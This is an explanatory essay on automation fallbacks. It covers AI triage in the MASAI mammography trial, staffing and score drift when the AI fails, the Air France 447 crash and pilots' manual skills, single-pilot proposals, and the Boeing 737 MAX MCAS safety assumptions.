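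False alarms also made the marks less useful. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, even on the most optimistic assumptions, a radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer found. Today's software is far better, so these figures are no guide to how a current system would perform. CAD did not replace any radiologists, so if it broke, they could read mammograms as they had before 1998.

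### The second reader

European guidelines recommend *double reading*, in which two radiologists examine every screening mammogram. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. The second reader therefore does about 2,300 readings for each additional cancer found. That is a lot of work when there are too few radiologists, so the second reading is an obvious place to save time.

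The Swedish trial MASAI tested whether radiologists could skip most of those readings without missing more cancers. It randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. A program called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of mammograms received each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program could also mark suspicious areas, and the radiologists viewed these marks after looking at the unmarked images.

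| | Reading with AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that the workload fell by 44.2% and radiologists found 29% more cancers without a significant rise in false alarms. Finding more cancers is not necessarily good, since some would never have caused trouble. The main outcome was therefore *interval cancers*, which screening does not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. They tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening.

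MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, unlike the Kenyan and Norwegian trials described earlier. The researchers decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for the lighter workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, with 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI group (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit of 1.18 fell narrowly within the 1.20 margin.

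The 20% margin was generous. At the control group's rate, it allowed about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women, while the second reader finds about 44 cancers per 100,000. Some cancers missed by a lone reader would stay hidden until the next screening round and not count as interval cancers, so dropping the second reader without adding AI might have raised interval cancers by less than 20%. But sensitivity was higher with AI, which makes it unlikely that the result was due only to the generous margin. On this evidence, the arrangement is at least as good as double reading while the software works.

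The trial included one small software failure, when Transpara could not process 342 of the mammograms in the AI group. These women received ordinary double reading, the original baseline. This was possible because the same radiologists were already double-reading the other half of the trial, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read. A programme that adopts the AI for everyone has no such second group and may no longer have enough staff to double-read.

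### When the AI is withdrawn

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women a year. Double reading takes 200,000 readings, not counting the meetings at which radiologists settle difficult cases. AI cuts the readings by 44%, to 112,000, and over several years the programme leaves posts unfilled until its staff can do only that many. If the AI is then withdrawn, the remaining radiologists will know it is gone and may be as skilled as ever, but they can double-read only 56,000 mammograms a year.

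They could instead read everyone's mammogram at least once, which would leave 12,000 readings for second opinions. But without the AI, they would have no scores showing which mammograms most needed one.

| Response to a year without the AI | Read twice | Read once | Unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep double reading | 56,000 | 0 | 44,000 |
| Read every mammogram | 12,000 | 88,000 | 0 |

Reading 88,000 mammograms once instead of twice would miss about 39 cancers that the original workflow would have found, at a rate of 0.44 per 1,000 women. Leaving 44,000 unread so that the rest could be read twice would be much worse, so a sensible programme would choose single reading unless it expected the AI back soon.

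Few technical faults last a year, but the AI could be unavailable for that long if a regulator withdrew it or its maker went out of business. Some overtime is enough to make up for a one-day fault. During a month-long fault, a programme that insists on double reading accumulates about 3,700 unread mammograms. These require about 4,100 readings once the AI returns, on top of the normal work. With 5% of its capacity to spare, the programme would take almost nine months to catch up.

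This is the simplest case of workflow removal. The entire loss is in $B_0 - B_t$, and retraining readers cannot repair it because they haven't lost any skill. Proposals to fly airliners with one pilot raise a similar problem.

None of this is inevitable, because hospitals need not employ fewer radiologists when the workload falls. In a *Lancet* news release quoted by AJMC (2026), Jessie Gommers said that the results may justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads and free them for other clinical tasks, which could shorten waiting times. If a hospital has kept enough radiologists, it can move some back to breast screening during an outage, though their other patients would have to wait.

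Single reading could also give new radiologists less practice. MASAI allowed only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging to do single readings. If a programme keeps that sensible rule, beginners can help read only the tenth of mammograms with the highest scores, unless the programme arranges extra readings for training. Fewer beginners may then become experienced readers, so the number of people able to double-read could shrink even without cuts to the budget for them.

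### When the scores drift

A drop in scores is harder to notice than an outage. If a hospital replaced its X-ray machines or changed how they process images, the new images might receive lower scores for the same breasts. Transpara would keep producing scores, and radiologists would keep reading the mammograms it sent them, but some mammograms that used to score 10 would now score 9 and get only one reader. The most visible effect would be a lighter workload, which managers are unlikely to complain about. An upward drift would soon be noticed because radiologists would have more to read.

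MASAI cannot show how large the risk is, since all its mammograms came from one manufacturer's machines. There is evidence that scores also shift between versions of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of an AI model on past mammograms. The older version scored 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found as 10, and the newer one scored 93.5% of them as 10. This was an improvement, but a 10 from one version is not equivalent to a 10 from another, so a programme that installs an update changes its rule for who gets a second reader.

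Crude drift is easy to detect. A programme that screens 100,000 women a year expects about 830 scores of 10 each month, and a fall to 500 would be very unlikely to be due to chance. A worse problem is drift that leaves the number of 10s unchanged but gives them to the wrong women. The programme can detect this only from cancers, which are rare and slow to appear. At the rate in MASAI's control group, a month of screening is followed by about 15 interval cancers over the next two years, and a 20% increase would add three.

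Checking a random sample doesn't solve this by itself. If the programme sent 5% of its 90,000 lower-scoring mammograms to a second reader, it would need 4,500 more readings a year, and the sample would contain only about three cancers. A set of stored mammograms with known outcomes is better for testing a software update, because the programme can run both versions on the same images. But the stored images came from the old machines, so the programme can't use them to test new ones. After a change of machine, the safest course would be to double-read every mammogram for a while and compare the new scores with the old, which again requires spare readers.

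### A cancer with a low score

The software can also give a low score to a woman who has cancer even when it is working as designed. Lång and colleagues report that, in earlier studies of the same version, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening were given a score of 10. The other 10% to 13% would go to a single radiologist. Double reading finds about 500 cancers per 100,000 women screened, so 50 to 65 women with cancer would lose their second reader because of a low score.

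Most of the low-scoring cancers would probably still be diagnosed, since the first reader usually finds the cancer. The second reader accounts for about 44 of the 500, or 9%. If that share is the same among low-scoring cancers, removing the second reader would mean missing four to six of them. The number would be higher if cancers that are hard for the AI are also hard for people, which seems likely. It would be higher still if the low score made the remaining radiologist less careful, as wrong suggestions did in the planted-error experiments described earlier.

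Against this, screening found about 140 more cancers per 100,000 women in MASAI's AI group. That is a good trade for the population, but a woman whose cancer scores 4 now gets one reader who has seen a reassuring score, where she would once have had two readers who saw no score. Her care does not fall back to the original baseline when the AI fails in this way, because the radiologist can disregard the score but cannot replace the second reader.

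In the same earlier studies, only 45% of interval cancers scored 10. This is a weaker objection than it first appears, because two human readers had already missed these cancers, so a low score often leaves the woman no worse off than before.

MASAI could give a better estimate of this harm than the rough one above. The researchers never ran the AI on the control group's mammograms, but they could do so now and see how often two readers caught cancers that the AI would have scored low. They could then compare this with how often single readers caught such cancers in the AI group. The estimate would be imprecise because the control group had only about 30 of these cancers.

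A programme can avoid the problem by using AI as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the mammogram went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. A low score did not cancel a radiologist's flag, and in an outage the programme would return to double reading. Hiding the AI's result also removes one weakness of American CAD, since a radiologist cannot drop a suspicion because the computer did not mark it. But using AI as a third reader saves no readings, and saving readings is much of the reason programmes want AI.

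### Whether double reading is a fair comparison

Supporters of triage by AI can reply that many programmes cannot sustain the workflow assumed in the staffing example. Lång and colleagues note that a shortage of breast radiologists makes double reading difficult in many countries, and demand is rising. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* predicts more work as guidelines extend screening to younger and older women. If the realistic alternative to AI is a result that arrives two months late, two prompt readings are the wrong baseline.

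This seems right but incomplete. The original baseline is what a programme achieved before the AI, including its delays, not what the guidelines recommended. Suppose the programme in the example had only enough radiologists for 150,000 readings a year. It could double-read 75,000 mammograms, and the rest would be late. If it then adopts AI and shrinks to 112,000 readings, it can double-read only 56,000 when the AI is withdrawn. Adopting the AI has reduced its double-reading capacity by 19,000 mammograms, not the 44,000 that a fully staffed programme would have lost. A programme that had staff for only 112,000 readings from the start would lose no capacity.

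But the reply depends on the programme having recorded, before it adopts the AI, how many readings its staff could do and how long women waited. The reply also weakens with time. If a health service trains fewer radiologists because it expects AI to do the work, the shortage ten years later is partly a result of the AI, so the shortage is no longer an independent reason for using it.

Software that reads mammograms also does not help with every shortage. The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State's breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that Ireland's health service is exploring AI because of rising demand and a lack of radiographers, who take the images. The Royal College of Radiologists, the UK's professional body for radiologists, warns in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* that AI will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists to cut delays.

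### Rules for monitoring and outages

Some programmes preserve the fallback by requiring two human readers whether or not AI is used. *Nationwide real-world implementation* reports that the German programme does this, so a mammogram there need not be left with only one reader if the software becomes unavailable.

The UK is testing arrangements that would need fewer readings. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the £10 million trial, called EDITH, began in November and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. Its rules are those of a trial, not of a routine service, but they deal with several of the failures above. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's entry in a public registry, describes three ways of reading, which each centre will use on different clinic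 days:

- two human readers and no AI;
- one human reader, with AI in place of the second;
- AI triage to one human reader or two, much as in MASAI.

When the AI cannot read a mammogram, for instance because of breast implants, two human readers read it. The same rule would presumably apply in an outage. The researchers will record how often the AI fails and compare the accuracy of different AI products on different manufacturers' X-ray machines, which addresses a gap in MASAI. The University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) also describes a short set-up period at each centre, when two experts may continue to read the mammograms as usual while the AI also examines them, so that staff can check that it is working as expected. Repeating this check after every change of machine or software would be a reasonable defence against drift.

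As in MASAI, the fallback works partly because of the trial itself. Every centre needs enough staff to double-read on the days without AI, so second readers are available when the software fails. A national rollout would end the AI-free days that require this staffing. The trial is meant to develop a method for monitoring the AI after a rollout, but its registry entry sets no minimum number of readers for a service that has come to depend on the AI.

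To keep double reading through an outage, the programme in the example would need at least another 88,000 readings a year, or about 7,300 a month, from radiologists who normally do other work. Those radiologists would also have to read enough mammograms in ordinary months to stay in practice, which would use some of the time the AI had saved.

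## Air France 447 and pilots' manual flying skill

Pilots who lose the autopilot have to take over within seconds, perhaps after hours without touching the controls, whereas a screening programme that loses its AI has days to rearrange its staff. Pilots normally know when the autopilot has disconnected, because an alarm sounds. The crew of Air France flight 447 got that alarm over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, and all 228 people on board died less than five minutes later.

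The fullest account is the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, France's air accident investigation authority. BEA waited 23 months for search teams to recover the flight recorders from the sea bed.

### From the alarm to the sea

The Airbus A330 was cruising from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at about 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud. The captain went to rest at about 2:02 UTC, leaving a co-pilot with 2,936 flying hours at the controls and another with 6,547 hours monitoring. Ice crystals then probably blocked all three *Pitot probes*, the forward-facing tubes that the aircraft used to measure its airspeed.

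| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust. The co-pilot takes the controls and raises the nose. |
| 2:10:16 | The monitoring pilot says that they have lost the speeds. |
| 2:10:36 | The left speed display is correct again. The aircraft is near 37,000 feet and still climbing. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously, and goes on for 54 seconds. |
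| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| 2:14:28 | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the sea. |

In a *stall*, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, but the co-pilot mostly kept it up. The aircraft climbed to a peak of about 38,000 feet and then fell with its nose raised and its engines working normally. None of the three pilots said it had stalled.

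The original fault made each speed display wrong for about a minute at most, although the readings failed again later because of the stall. BEA simulated about the first 50 seconds without the co-pilot's inputs, and the simulated aircraft gradually rolled to one side but hardly changed pitch or altitude. The procedure for this fault was to switch off the automatic systems and set a nose angle and engine thrust known to keep the aircraft level, but neither co-pilot called for it.

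### More than the loss of an autopilot

The pilots knew that the autopilot had disconnected but not why. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the screen that lists faults showed only the consequences, in a quick succession of messages. One message gave a maximum speed and none gave a minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. An alert for leaving the assigned altitude sounded during 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning.

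The crew knew they had lost the autopilot, but at the same time some of the remaining automation was giving wrong guidance. The *flight director* is a pair of bars on the main display that show the pilot where to point the nose. The bars disappeared and came back several times, and when the stall warning began they indicated that the nose should go up. BEA thinks the bars probably influenced the co-pilot, though it could not be sure that he followed them.

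The stall warning was also confusing. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the software treated the readings of the wings' angle to the airflow as invalid and silenced the warning. Lowering the nose made the readings valid again, and the warning restarted. At least twice the co-pilot responded by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped.

The aircraft also handled differently without reliable speeds. The A330's computers normally prevent a pilot from stalling it, but they switched to a mode that lacks this protection. Pitch still responded to the stick almost as usual, but the pilot had direct control of roll, and the co-pilot immediately became absorbed in stopping the wings from rocking. In this mode, the A330 can slow down and stall without the pilot pulling back on the stick, whereas in a conventional aircraft the pilot has to pull back more and more to hold altitude as it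 slows, and can feel the stall approaching.

Neither co-pilot had trained in hand-flying at high altitude. They had practised stalls at around 10,000 feet, where the margin before a stall is much larger than at cruising altitude, and in exercises where they expected the warning. The co-pilot at the controls had flown 368 hours in the previous six months, but these included only 18 take-offs and 16 landings, the phases in which airline pilots do most of their hand-flying. Both men had practised handling a loss of airspeed readings in a simulator during those six months, but the exercise produced none of the fault messages they faced over the Atlantic.

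These pilots had never learned to hand-fly an airliner in the cruise, so "deskilling" is the wrong word for much of what happened. Bainbridge's warning about operators who follow a generation trained on manual control fits better. In the earlier notation, $B_t$ was low for this task from the start of their careers, and the displays and warnings then increased $B_t - A_f$.

### The crews who coped

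The BEA studied thirteen similar cases in which Airbus A330s or A340s lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. The autopilot disconnected every time, and every aircraft stayed within its safe limits. Altitude varied by about 1,000 feet, apart from some deliberate descents. So crews could usually fly the aircraft through this fault.

BEA found no sign that any of the thirteen crews had used the procedure that Airbus and the airlines had planned for them to use, and four had not recognised the problem as unreliable airspeed. The stall warning sounded in nine of the cases, and crews who heard it tended to dismiss it. In another case, in 2003, the pilots of a TAM flight reacted to the autopilot disconnecting much as the Air France co-pilot did, and one of them pulled the stick all the way back. But they pushed the nose down hard when the stall warning sounded, and their altitude changed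 by less than 600 feet.

Because these flights ended well, Air France, Airbus and the authorities believed the procedure was controlling the risk. They concentrated on preventing ice in the probes and missed that crews were not using the procedure. An organisation can make the same mistake if it checks only whether people coped when its automation failed.

Thirteen good outcomes are also weak evidence of a low risk. If each case had the same chance $c$ of ending in disaster, the chance of thirteen good outcomes would be $(1-c)^{13}$, which stays above 5% until $c$ reaches about 21%. The record was therefore compatible with losing an aircraft in one in five such failures, though the true figure was presumably far lower. BEA also left out several other known cases because it lacked data on them.

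### Which skills fade

Most pilots who lose an autopilot do so in easier conditions than the crew of Air France 447 faced, so that accident alone is weak evidence of how skilled pilots are in general. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged 17,844 flying hours, in a simulator. The pilots flew arrivals, approaches and abandoned landings with different amounts of automation, beside a co-pilot who carried out orders but offered no help.

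In a 1971 experiment, researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and then retested them. The pilots kept their well-learned hand-eye skills but had become much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight.

Casner and colleagues found the same division in pilots who had never stopped flying. These are some of their results:

| Task without the usual automation | Errors |
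|---|---|
| Staying on course by hand during the arrival | 1 of 48 |
| Holding an assigned altitude by hand during the arrival | 5 of 48 |
| Tuning a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Recognising the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Flying the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

The first two rows cover scanning the instruments and moving the controls, and the pilots were a little rusty at these skills. During the arrival, they strayed from an assigned speed in 15% of cases without the autopilot or flight director and in 8% with the autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. They did worse during an abandoned landing, when they were rushed, and missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the two hand-flying conditions.

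The other rows come from a test of navigating without the flight management computer, which normally follows the route and moves on to each new leg. The pilots could still work the old radio equipment, but they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and prepare for the next step. Only one of the 16 made none of the errors the researchers counted.

The researchers also blocked the simulator's airspeed system and secretly disabled the warnings that would have identified the fault. Every pilot noticed that something was wrong and 15 of the 16 eventually diagnosed it, but 15 also flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Half of the pilots set it off no more than twice, and the others set it off 4 to 13 times. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose, which is what the Air France co-pilot needed to do. But the simulator showed a consistent false speed, without the many messages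 that the Air France crew faced.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these skills if they follow what the computer does, and lose them if they don't. This is plausible and resembles the explanation that the Polish endoscopists had become less attentive rather than less skilled. But the study had only 16 pilots, so the true correlations could be much weaker, and some people may simply be worse at both concentrating and navigating.

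The study has no earlier scores for these pilots, so it measures $B_t$ but not the loss $B_0 - B_t$. The pilots may always have made some of these errors, although all 16 said their early training included plenty of radio beacon navigation. They had also flown about a quarter of their hours in aircraft without a flight management computer. Pilots who start their careers with the computer have less skill to retain, and Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result on hand-flying applies only to people who once mastered it.

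### More practice, of the right kind

Air France gave its Airbus pilots an extra simulator session in summer 2009. It covered unreliable airspeed during take-off and cruise, high-altitude flight without the usual protections, and the approach to a stall. Airbus recommended similar training to airlines that September. BEA later asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to require regular practice hand-flying near a stall, including at high altitude, and to add surprise to training scenarios.

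Manufacturers, airlines and regulators had already produced a guide to *upset recovery*, which means regaining control of an aircraft that has left its normal range of attitudes or speeds. American and European rules now require airline pilots to train for it. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also urged airlines to let pilots hand-fly more on ordinary flights.

Pilots can easily practise hand-flying on ordinary flights, but this may preserve the wrong skills. Of the pilots Casner and colleagues tested, 11 at least sometimes switched off the autopilot but kept the flight director on. Only two at least sometimes flew without either, and none practised navigating by radio beacon alone. A pilot who follows the flight director's bars practises moving the controls, a skill that holds up fairly well anyway, while the computer still works out where the aircraft should go. Casner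 and colleagues recommend some practice without the bars and more frequent practice in navigating and diagnosing faults, perhaps on an ordinary computer. They also suggest that pilots monitor the automation more actively, but doubt whether people can stay attentive to a system that seldom fails.

It is hard to tell whether the changes have reduced accidents, because crashes like this one are so rare that several years without one are weak evidence. Simulator studies give some reason for caution. Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training, and they handled the faults no better than the rest. The group was too small to reveal anything but a large benefit, but the Air France co-pilots had also rehearsed the right fault and then failed to recognise it when it looked different. Training that varies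 the symptoms and surprises the crew seems more promising than repeating a familiar exercise, although a pilot in a simulator always half expects something to go wrong.

### When a weaker fallback is worth having

Flying became far safer over the decades in which automation spread through the cockpit, though better engines, terrain warnings and training also contributed. Few people would accept a return to the accident rates of the 1960s in exchange for pilots who were better at flying by hand.

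This argument is about averages. Let $q$ be the share of flights on which the automation fails, and $c$ the chance that a failure ends in an accident. The accident rate from failed automation is then

$$q \times c.$$

Suppose an old autopilot fails on one flight in 1,000, and well-practised crews crash after one failure in 10,000, which makes one accident in 10 million flights. A new autopilot fails on one flight in 100,000, but crews are out of practice and crash after one failure in 1,000, which makes one accident in 100 million flights. In this invented example, flying is ten times safer even though the fallback is ten times worse. Because failures are 100 times rarer, $c$ could rise 100-fold before the gain disappeared. The example leaves out accidents that the autopilot prevents while it is working, for instance by sparing a tired crew hours of hand-flying.

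I find this convincing as a defence of autopilots.

This argument also avoids a difficulty with medical tools that help most patients and harm a few, because every passenger gets both the safer routine flight and the small risk of a bad handover. But it does not make the autopilot fail-to-baseline. The argument is that failures are rare enough to accept, even though they leave people worse off than they would have been without the automation.

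The weak point is $c$, which has to be estimated from a handful of failures or from assumptions about pilots. Before the accident, the authorities had classed a total loss of airspeed readings as "major", assuming that crews would diagnose it quickly and follow the procedure. BEA concluded that the accident did not support those assumptions. EASA's test pilots then repeated the failure in a simulator and confirmed the classification, but test pilots who know what is coming are a poor guide to how a surprised crew will react. The approval of the Boeing 737 MAX relied on similar assumptions about pilots.

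The two quantities are also linked, since pilots who face fewer failures get less practice at handling them. An airline can have both a good autopilot and practised pilots. To lower $q$, Air France replaced the probes on its A330s and A340s with a newer model, finishing ten days after the accident. To lower $c$, it added simulator sessions. The low average accident rate is a reason to use the autopilot but not to skip the practice.

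### One pilot awake in the cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. EASA calls this *extended minimum-crew operations* and requires it to be as safe as flying with two pilots throughout. A more ambitious idea is to have only one pilot for the whole flight. Some small business jets already fly that way. However, Godlewski (2026) reports in *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* that the FAA has withdrawn permission for some Cessna Citations, citing safety concerns and widespread noncompliance with the earlier rules.

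For airliners, the main evidence is a study that Dutch and German aerospace research centres carried out for EASA. It drew on earlier research, interviews, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, conclude that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They give several reasons:

- A second pilot notices within about 90 seconds, on average, that a colleague has become incapacitated, and no available sensor is as reliable.
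- Nobody checks the lone pilot's decisions. In one experiment a pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the mistake stood until the other pilot came back.
- People can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking.
- The lone pilot cannot leave the seat to use the toilet.

Flight 447 shows how much the delay after waking could matter. The emergency lasted four minutes and 23 seconds, and the aircraft was close to a stall after 46 seconds, so a sleeping colleague could not have helped in time. But the flight had two pilots at the controls and still crashed. The monitoring co-pilot noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. BEA considered these instructions enough to manage the situation for the moment, but the correction was too small. A second pilot makes it more likely that someone catches an error but doesn't guarantee that the crew will correct it.

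The study also stops short of concluding that one pilot is less safe. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to support the lone pilot, so they could not test them. In one experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well after an interrupted rest, though by then the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit. Rutten and colleagues point out that pilots already fly alone for short periods, for instance while the other pilot naps for up to 45 minutes.

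The argument from average safety gives this proposal little support as it stands. Autopilots made up for a weaker fallback by preventing accidents on ordinary flights. Letting one pilot sleep does not make equipment fail less often, and it probably raises $c$, so any gain in safety would have to come from new automation or better-rested pilots. Rutten and colleagues could not tell whether pilots would be better rested. If airlines also used the change to carry fewer pilots on long flights, they would remove part of the fallback, as a screening programme does when it stops using second readers.

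Unions oppose reduced crews, and ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* announces that the transport workers' federation has joined a campaign against them. Unions have jobs to protect as well as passengers, but EASA, the European regulator, has reached a similar position on the present evidence. In January 2025 it postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025). In June it published research concluding that equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, as AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports. Before reconsidering, EASA wants cockpits that can manage a lone pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health and provide automatic safety backups, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*.

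## The Boeing 737 MAX and the assumption that pilots would cope

Both Boeing 737 MAX airliners that crashed in 2018 and 2019 had two pilots at the controls. The aircraft's safety assessment had assumed that if one automatic function went wrong, the crew would recognise the problem at once and deal with it by flying the aircraft in the ordinary way. Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator, but without most of the alarms that a real failure could set off.

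Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), compares what Boeing assumed with what the crews faced. It draws on the preliminary accident reports, and the NTSB said when publishing it that it does not analyse the pilots' actions.

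### A function that could act again and again

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to the MAX because its engines, which are larger than those on earlier 737s, tend to push the nose up when the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wings meet the air, is already high. MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the measured angle passed a threshold, MCAS turned the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to lower the nose. When the angle dropped, MCAS turned the stabilizer back.

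Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again. This is reasonable when the angle really is high, but a faulty sensor can keep giving a high reading whatever the aircraft does, so lowering the nose doesn't end the cycle. The MAX had two of these sensors, and a high reading from either one could activate MCAS.

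Even if a crew corrects most of each MCAS input, the uncorrected remainders can add up. If the pilots undo 80% of every input, then after five inputs the stabilizer is out of position by the equivalent of one full input. They can hold the nose up by pulling on the control column, which moves the elevators, but they have to keep pulling for as long as the stabilizer is out of position.

MCAS acted when it should not have, so to return to ordinary flying, the pilots had to stop the software and undo what it had done. If it had stopped working instead, they would have had an aircraft that handled slightly worse in unusual conditions.

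### What Boeing assumed

Manufacturers sort possible failures into classes by severity, and the class determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, crew procedures and training. Boeing classed unwanted MCAS activation as "major", meaning it was unlikely and could reduce control or add to the crew's workload. The two more serious classes are "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

The classification depended on how the crew would respond. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column and, if the movement continued, would recognise a *runaway stabilizer*. Crews learn the procedure for this known fault by heart: hold the column firmly, switch off the automatic systems, cut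 power to the stabilizer's motor with two cutout switches, and trim by hand.

Part of the reasoning was close to circular. The FAA's flight test guide assumed that pilots would immediately act to remove heavy control forces, and concluded that such forces would not last for any significant time. This assumption excluded the possibility that a crew would still be pulling on the column several minutes later.

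According to the Indonesian investigators, as quoted by AirInsight, the expected response time was three seconds. They found that the Lion Air pilots reacted to the growing force on the column and not to MCAS itself. Because the pilots first countered that force by pulling, the investigators considered it understandable that they took longer to use the trim switches.

Boeing put pilots in a simulator and moved the stabilizer as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and saw the nose drop. But Boeing triggered the movement directly, without simulating the sensor fault that might cause it, so the pilots did not experience the fault's other effects. Accounts differ on how far the stabilizer moved. Boeing told the NTSB that the tests covered MCAS at its maximum authority. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*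 reports the Indonesian finding that Boeing did not test the full movement possible at low speed, or repeated activations.

### What the crews faced

On both accident flights, the left sensor gave a falsely high angle from around take-off. Before MCAS activated, this false reading had already set off the captain's *stick shaker*, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and made the left and right displays show different speeds and altitudes.

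| Assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots recognise the unwanted movement | It came on top of a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude |
| They trim away the force and the problem is over | MCAS acted again five seconds after they stopped trimming |
| Countering it takes no exceptional strength | The Lion Air pilots pulled with up to 100 pounds of force, according to Fortune (2018) |
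| They follow the runaway stabilizer procedure | Neither accident crew began it at the first MCAS input |

The Lion Air crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting, and then retracted them. MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times over the next six minutes. The pilots countered each time with the trim switches, but only partly in the last few cases. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that they did not know MCAS existed. The pattern also differed from a textbook stabilizer runaway, because the stabilizer moved, stopped when the pilots used the switches, and moved again after a pause.

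A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several MCAS inputs, the captain cut the power with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and cut it again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely. So pilots could cope with this fault, but even this crew did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Their success also did little to protect the next crew. According to the NTSB, the captain told an engineer about three warnings after landing, but the NTSB's list does not include the stabilizer moving by itself.

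By the time of the Ethiopian crash, pilots had some information. On 7 November 2018 the FAA had ordered a change to the flight manual that described the symptoms and told crews to use the cutout switches and leave them off. Regulators, including Ethiopia's, required airlines to give pilots written instructions but did not require formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

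The Ethiopian captain partly corrected the first MCAS input and fully corrected the second, but the nose was still trimmed too low. The crew then discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. The switches stopped MCAS but also disconnected the pilots' electric trim, the easiest way to undo MCAS's earlier inputs, so the pilots had to keep pulling back on the control column. The data suggest that the electric trim was back on about half a minute before impact. The pilots briefly trimmed the nose up twice, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again.

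### What the assumption explains

In comments quoted by Aviation Week, the NTSB said that the Ethiopian crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures that existed at the time. Ethiopia's final report does not address the crew's actions, according to Flightradar24. That omission is a weakness, and the NTSB is unlikely to have been simply defending Boeing, whose assumptions it had criticised in 2019. But crews can recover from many failures if they do everything right, so safety assessors have to estimate how often real crews will. Of the three crews that faced this fault, one landed the aircraft.

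Parts of the design would have been wrong however skilled the pilots were. MCAS could act on one sensor while the other showed a normal angle, so a single faulty sensor could activate it wrongly. It could also repeat its action without limit. Pilots could not be expected to understand a function nobody had told them about.

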